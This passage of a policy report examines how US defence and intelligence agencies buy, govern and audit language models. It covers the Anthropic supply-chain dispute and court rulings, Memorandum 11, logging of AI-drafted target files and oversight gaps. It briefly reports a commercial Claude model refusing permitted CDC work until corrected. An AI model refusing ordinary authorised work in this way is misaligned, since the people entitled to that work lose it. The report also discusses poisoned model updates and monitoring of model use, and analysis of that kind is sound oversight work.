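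The interim guidance is mostly about privacy. Under Executive Order 12333, the main set of rules on how intelligence agencies handle information about Americans, strict duties begin once an agency "collects" such information. Commercial models are trained on huge amounts of text that includes personal details, but the government's lawyers decided that buying a model does not generally count as collecting its training data.

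Using a model can count as collecting information about Americans. Suppose an analyst asks who owns a warehouse, and the model names an American citizen on whom the agency has no information. If she saves or uses the answer, she is presumed to have collected it under AGORA's text of the guidance. Agencies are also expected to explore ways of marking information about Americans that comes from a model. For prompts designed to find such information, they need only consider "what documentation, if any" to keep. A log kept for privacy could also help an investigator trace a wrong claim to its source, but the guidance does not call for one for ordinary questions about missiles.

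Before buying a model, an agency should review its purpose, its function and, as far as practicable, the data behind it. The model's expected value should outweigh any risks the agency can't reduce. The guidance doesn't explain how to measure the value or the risks.

In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman objects to requiring agencies that train a model further on their own files to follow the usual rules on searching, keeping and sharing information about Americans. Those rules assume a database of separate records, but a trained model has no record to delete. Feldman expects cautious agencies to give up on adapting models and buy commercial ones they can't inspect.

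That would be a loss for oversight, since an agency that trains its own model at least knows what went into the last stage of training and controls when the model changes. But the guidance does not forbid such training, and models do sometimes repeat passages they were trained on. Feldman himself mentions Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama that Scale AI trained on military doctrine and the law of war and that is used on classified networks. Agencies can also connect a commercial model to their files through retrieval, without changing the model.

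Government lawyers were supposed to review the guidance every six months, but Feldman found no public revision. It may be part of the "associated guidance" that Memorandum 11 rescinded in June 2026, because the lawyers wrote it to accompany Memorandum 25 and refer throughout to the risk framework that came with that memorandum. Executive Order 12333 applies either way.

### The 2025 agreements and "any lawful use"

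In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to "integrate and optimize AI capabilities" across the department. This description comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in a later lawsuit arising from the relationship. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value that summer. It is unconfirmed whether any of the four agreements set a required accuracy or gave the Pentagon rights to logs.

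The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security, through other companies' platforms. Under this arrangement, if a summary of the warehouse file omits the pipe merchant, the model's maker and the company that built the search can each blame the other's product. An accuracy clause therefore works best in the contract with the company that delivers the complete system.

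On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy that set the 30-day goal for fielding new models. In it, he also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the supplier can't forbid a use that the law allows.

The clause does not prevent the Pentagon from limiting its own staff or from demanding accuracy, logs and tests. But it makes the law the only outside limit on use, and American law contains little about software that recommends targets. It may be lawful for a model to draft a target file that nobody checks against the original reports, if the commander reasonably believes the target is valid. A supplier that considered this reckless could advise against it but could not write a ban into the contract.

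### The dispute with Anthropic

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users were looser than those for its ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon had asked the company to drop every limit. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance.

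Under Secretary Emil Michael objected that terms stricter than the law would give Anthropic an "operational veto". He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said on December 4 the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

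On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The air campaign against Iran, in which Central Command used Claude, began on February 28.

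Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. A day later, Michael sent Anthropic a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, a military procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

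| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, California | Blocked the measures for the time being |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| August 27 | District court, California | Found the measures unlawful |
| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, by two votes to one |

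In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The procurement law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no basis for expecting Anthropic to do so. The government had first argued that the company might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. By the summer it was arguing only that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that no law supported banning contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

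The appeals court deferred much more to the Pentagon. When it refused to suspend the designation, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

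The courts disagree partly because of the wording of the laws. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system to "deny" its operation. The majority held that neither verb implies a bad motive, so the risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who deceive the government. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

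CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had joined a brief on Anthropic's side. Its worry has some basis, because a supplier that insisted on a human check of every target summary would also be limiting lawful uses and so might risk exclusion too.

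Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on November 20, and no later decision is confirmed. The designation still stands under the 2018 law, although a court has struck it down under the other law. The Pentagon has meanwhile replaced Claude, and a victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to use it again.

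### Whether a vendor should restrict military use

The main argument for letting vendors set limits is that a model's maker has usually tested it more than anyone else and may know of failures the buyer has not yet encountered. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations. He also argued on moral grounds that a few uses of AI can undermine democratic values even where the law permits them. A company that believes this can decline to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

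The case against vendor limits is about authority and predictability. Officials answer to elected leaders for how they use force, while a company's managers do not. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Staff planning a strike can't wait for a company to respond. If companies set different limits, officers using the same system might also have to follow different rules depending on which model responded.

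Vendors' restrictions can also block work by accident. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners corrected this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how they did so. During a missile attack, even a short delay in correcting such a refusal might be too long.

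Planners can account for a ban they know about beforehand, such as one on autonomous weapons, and buy another product for that job. But a vendor that decides on exceptions during an operation becomes part of the chain of command. Michael's account of the December meeting is the main evidence that Anthropic wanted such a role. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its two written limits.

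A contractual limit is also hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block particular uses on the Pentagon's systems. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but only the government could read the scores. A breach would have become known only if the Pentagon looked for it or somebody leaked it.

The dispute mattered less for analysis and targeting than its prominence suggests. Anthropic's terms included both of its limits while Central Command used Claude in Maven, but neither limit required anyone to open the driver's report before approving a strike on the warehouse. The contract could impose a duty to warn, requiring the company to disclose which uses it had tested, what error rates it had found and which uses it advised against. This would address the company's strongest argument without giving it a veto. The Pentagon would still decide, but it would have to record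 why it had gone against the advice.

### From one vendor to eight

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon widened the list of frontier AI vendors allowed on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They cite a Breaking Defense report whose headline has the number as seven. The eighth vendor may be Anthropic, whose models the department was still phasing out.

Having more vendors reduces the power of any one of them. If a company insists on a limit, raises its prices or supplies a bad update, the Pentagon can move the work elsewhere. Hegseth made the same point to Anthropic in February, when he said he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. Competition could also improve oversight if the department chose between models by comparing their errors on its own files.

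Each model needs its own tests, but Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not added evaluation facilities, staff or lawyers to match the longer list. Basic checks would need a modest staff. If each of eight companies released four models a year, and people checked 3,000 outputs from each model at three minutes apiece, the work would take 4,800 hours a year, or fewer than three full-time staff. Testing each model separately for ten uses would take about 27 staff. That is a small cost beside agreements worth up to $200 million each, although finding people with the right clearances and knowledge could be harder than paying them.

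Switching between vendors also makes errors harder to trace. A target file might contain one company's summary of another company's translation. Unless the contracts require every supplier to record its model's name and version in the same format, an investigator may be unable to tell which model introduced a mistake.

### Memorandum 11 and safety updates

Memorandum 11 turned the Pentagon's position in the dispute into policy for all national security agencies. The agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that agency personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations summarises this as a ban on "kill switches".

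As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts under which such a company is only a subcontractor, as Anthropic was for Maven. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year, for instance for urgent operations or testing, and must report each to the White House within 30 days.

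Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), advice from a law firm to government contractors, predicts that these policies will become contract requirements. The firm reads the termination rule as aimed at companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is less definite, because it refers to a company's "capability" to prevent use, which may not include a written limit that the company can't enforce technically.

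The government could also use the same rule against poor quality, because the memorandum's policies include reliability and testing. A company that kept supplying models with known faults would violate those policies. But without an error threshold in the contract, the government would have difficulty showing that a model was unreliable enough. Ending a contract "for default" normally requires showing that the supplier broke its terms, although the government can end one "for convenience" without proving any fault.

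The approval rule helps oversight because it lets the government repeat its tests before each material change. The rule changes little on classified networks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Any improvement required training a replacement model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before operational use. The rule would matter more for a model that runs on the vendor's own servers, where the company could otherwise adjust filters and instructions at any time. "Materially" has no definition, so companies may ask permission for trivial changes or make important ones without asking.

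The rule also delays repairs. Suppose a vendor discovers that its model drops the word "probably" from 2 percent of summaries and has a corrected version ready. An agency that produces 10,000 summaries a month would send out about 13 more faulty ones if approval took two days, and about 200 if it took thirty. In the meantime, only the government could switch off the faulty version, even if analysts were using it for target files. The contract therefore has to name an official who can do so at any hour.

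A contract could set out a separate procedure for urgent fixes. The vendor would report the fault within a day, and the agency would warn its analysts and suspend the riskiest uses. Testers would run a short set of cases on the corrected version and keep the old one available in case the fix broke something else. Whether any agency has such a procedure is unconfirmed. Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until October 3, 2026, to update their purchasing processes, but the updates it required were meant to bring in new models from several vendors faster.

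The threat of termination may also discourage vendors from reporting problems. Michael's memorandum on Anthropic listed as one reason for distrust that the company's leaders had questioned how the military was using Claude. Another company that suspects its model is unreliable in target files could decide it is safer not to ask how the model is being used. Agencies could remove that fear by stating in their contracts that reporting a fault, or asking how staff use a model, never counts as conduct against policy.

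## Records, audits and review by outsiders

A contract can give an agency the right to logs, but someone still has to decide what to record in them. Suppose missiles hit the warehouse and rescuers find only steel pipe. An investigator asks why the target folder said that two independent sources had reported missiles there. A language model drafted the text and an analyst edited it, so the investigator needs to know what each contributed, and can't tell from the folder, the agencies' votes or the commander's signature.

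### What a log must contain

The investigator could answer most of their questions with seven kinds of record. The table shows a hypothetical log for the warehouse and what the investigator would have without one.

| Record | With the log | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and standing instructions | "What evidence is there of missiles at the warehouse?" | The analyst remembers the topic but not the wording |
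| Retrieved documents, in order | The model got the 40 best passages, and the pipe merchant's record ranked 61st | Nobody knows whether the search found the record |
| Model version | The exact version, since replaced | "Maven's language model" |
| Output | "Human and allied reporting independently confirm that the building holds missiles" | Only the final folder survives |
| Human edits | The analyst changed "missile trailers" to "covered trailers" and left the rest | Nobody knows who wrote "independently" |
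| Approver and warnings | An officer's name, and one dismissed alert about old intelligence | A signature on a list |
| Time spent and files opened | Six minutes for the analyst, who opened only the image; 50 seconds for the officer, who opened nothing | Both remember a careful review |

The investigator can see from the log that the search left out the merchant, that the model added a claim of independence that no report supported, and that the analyst caught one error but missed another. The agency can then give the model more passages and have software flag words such as "independently". The log contains no request to the collectors about the ally's unnamed source, whom closer reading could not have identified.

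Without the log, the investigator can prove that the sentence is false but not how it got there. The agency might then retrain its analysts or buy a new model but keep the search settings that hid the merchant's record.

### Why running the prompt again is not enough

An agency without logs could ask the question again, but the model may have changed since, as Maven's did in 2026. The documents will have changed too. Damage reports and news stories about pipe are added to the store after the strike, so a new search may rank the merchant's record near the top.

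The same model can give different answers when run again on the same documents, so a few reruns can easily miss a fault that occurs in one run out of ten. Even if the word "independent" appeared in a rerun's description of the two reports, the analyst might still have added it herself the first time.

If the agency has kept the model version and the exact passages it summarized, investigators could rerun the case 200 times to estimate how often the fault occurs. If it occurs in one run out of ten, about 100 of every 1,000 similar summaries may contain it, and the agency should recheck the targets based on those summaries.

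The log would take up little storage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, reported nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. That is about 8 gigabytes of text a day, or 3 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Protecting the log is harder, since a spy could use it to learn what analysts ask and which reports they trust. Someone outside the unit should hold it, so that the people under investigation can't edit it.

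### A strike that the military could not trace

In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that image recognition from Project Maven had helped find targets. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* (2024) also quotes her promise that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end".

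One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, describes how reporters asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. An expert quoted in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* said this raised "every red flag I can think of".

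The second answer undermines the first, because finding no sign of AI is weak evidence if nobody recorded when staff used it. A lack of records does not show that AI caused the death, either. The command could have answered the question if the strike record had included a single field listing the tools that contributed.

Other cases probably have the same gap. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and reports that the assessments have not covered the technology used to choose targets. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on its AI-generated products. The military could copy that notice into the target folder and then into the strike record.

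The case also shows that an agency should keep its logs for more than a year. The condolence letter is dated almost a year after the strike, and the investigation appeared after two years. Intelligence agencies usually apply a one-year minimum to cited sources that might disappear, which would have been too short here.

### Who can look

Ashley Deeks, a law professor, calls AI in secret programmes a "double black box" because secrecy surrounds software that is already hard to understand. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that this will make it harder for the usual overseers to identify unlawful conduct. These overseers have different powers, and several have lost staff or members since 2025.

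Inspectors general work inside a department or agency and can read classified logs. The defence secretary can stop an investigation that touches operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must then be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. It is unconfirmed whether any inspector general has since published a report on language models in analysis or targeting.

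The Government Accountability Office, which published the October report on the Pentagon's AI guidelines, has less access to the intelligence agencies than to the Pentagon. A 2011 directive, ICD 114, generally keeps it from reviewing intelligence analysis and analytic techniques, so it could examine the Pentagon's purchase of a summarising tool more easily than the CIA's use of one. House appropriators proposed halving the office's budget in 2025, but Congress kept it roughly level.

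Congressional committees can demand classified briefings and withhold money, but they may not know what to ask. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI on Iran. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was still confident that strikes had a human in the loop. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) has since set out questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and civilian protection.

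Some lawmakers want to settle these questions in law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a July bill, would require named responsible people, as the House defence bill would. For five years, it would also require commanders or operators to verify targets with a second source, which Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes as non-AI. Checking compliance would require a log of which source they used. The main reason for a statute, which Tsotniashvili gives in Small Wars Journal (2026), is that officials can waive or "quietly" revise a directive without asking Congress.

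The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has shown that an outside body can publish useful findings about secret programmes. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* credits the board's reports on telephone records and internet surveillance with explaining how those programmes worked and how effective they were. But the board's remit is counterterrorism, so the warehouse would probably fall outside it. In January 2025 the administration removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. It is unconfirmed whether the board has regained a quorum or examined any of these tools.

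Courts rarely review strikes. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, ruling that it raised a political question that judges should not decide. The warehouse's owner would face the same obstacle. Court cases on other subjects have nevertheless revealed facts about AI. The public learned about Claude's risk scores from Anthropic's contract dispute, and about Grok's use in Iran from a pollution lawsuit.

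Civilian-harm investigators outside government can interview witnesses and examine satellite images. They could establish, perhaps within days, that the warehouse held pipe, but they could not see the prompt or the dismissed warning. Only the military's own investigators can connect the harm to the file, and their assessments have not covered the software.

### The hearing of September 16, 2026

Congress heard from several outside critics at a hearing called the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan group of House members that cannot act on bills. Its co-chairs, the Democrat James McGovern and the Republican Chris Smith, listed five witnesses:

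- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston's Applied Ethics Center

Witnesses at a hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, Oliverio reported. The evidence on automation bias and review times supports the warning, and a commander's signature doesn't show whether the review took 50 seconds or an hour. However, a hearing can't establish how often approval fails in practice.

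No Pentagon official was on the witness list, and it is unconfirmed whether the department has responded. Stanley (2026) came closest to an answer four months earlier, when he told a House subcommittee that Maven's engineers build tools that "amplify human judgment". He described faster work and more users, neither of which shows how often people reject the tools' suggestions.

### The Brennan Center's criticisms and the government's case

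Toh and Ayoub (2026) argued in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report published in March, that the military's use of AI had grown faster than the means of checking it. The Pentagon often hides even basic information from Congress and the public, including which systems it is adopting, whether they work and whether their use complies with the law of war. Its AI inventories are secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023.

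Toh and Ayoub also doubt that the Pentagon can always check these systems itself. Private companies own many of them, so the department may lack the data it needs to monitor their performance. They add that the cuts to testing and civilian-harm work came as technology companies were gaining influence over the testing and oversight of their own products.

The al-Rawi case, which Airwars published the same month, supports the complaint about missing information. The Pentagon has since released some figures, but mostly on use and speed. Stanley testified that Maven had four times as many users and had cut the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours.

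The government wants that speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named targeting among the activities that benefit, Lee reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). But automatic logging takes no staff time. If reviewers also had to type a 30-second explanation for each of 1,000 targets, they would spend about eight hours, or 3.5 percent of the 240 staff hours in the earlier example.

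There are good reasons to keep individual logs classified, though they apply less to totals. A log may include a detail that only a few people know, such as that crates arrived twice in March, and publishing it could expose the source. A list of retrieved reports would show the enemy where American collection is thin. If the enemy knew the model and its search settings, it could practise writing false pages that rank well.

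### Figures that could be public

The military already publishes details about strikes that are more sensitive than whether AI was used. A civilian-harm report by CJTF-OIR, the US-led task force against Islamic State, gives the date, place and map coordinates of a strike in Iraq that probably killed one civilian and injured two. Adding whether software helped select the target would reveal little more to an enemy.

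An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have required an unclassified report on the accuracy of military AI tools, their false positives and negatives, and the consequences of any errors, with an optional classified annex. Whether the House adopted it is unconfirmed. The same format could include figures on the people who review the output:

| Figure | What it would show | What to keep classified |
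|---|---|---|
| Override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change | Whether review affects the outcome | The targets |
| Median review time, and the time for the fastest tenth | Whether reviewers could have opened the sources | Results for single days or units |
| Share of planted errors caught | How well reviewers find mistakes | Which deceptions they miss |
| Share of old-intelligence warnings overridden | Whether warnings stop anyone | Age limits for each type of target |
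| Share of targets that outside agencies vetted | How often people outside the command looked | Each agency's votes |
| Share of civilian-harm reviews that checked for AI | Whether investigators look for it | The evidence in each case |

The public now has to rely on anecdotes about how long staff spend reviewing each target. An Israeli intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target that Lavender proposed, according to Airwars, but that is only one person's account. An official median could show how long a typical review took, although staff might leave files open to make their reviews look longer.

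An override rate is misleading on its own. Suppose two commands each review 1,000 proposals and reject 30. In the first, 30 proposals are wrong, and reviewers catch 27 of them and reject 3 valid ones. In the second, 150 are wrong, and reviewers catch 30 and reject no valid ones. Both have an override rate of 3 percent, but the first approves 3 wrong targets and the second approves 120. Planting known errors among the proposals would reveal the difference, since the first command's reviewers catch 90 percent of mistakes and the second's only 20 percent.

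Current figures could still help an enemy. If it learned that review times had fallen sharply during an offensive, it might set up decoys while the staff were too busy to notice. The Pentagon could avoid this by publishing six-month totals after a six-month delay and giving the committees the current figures in secret.
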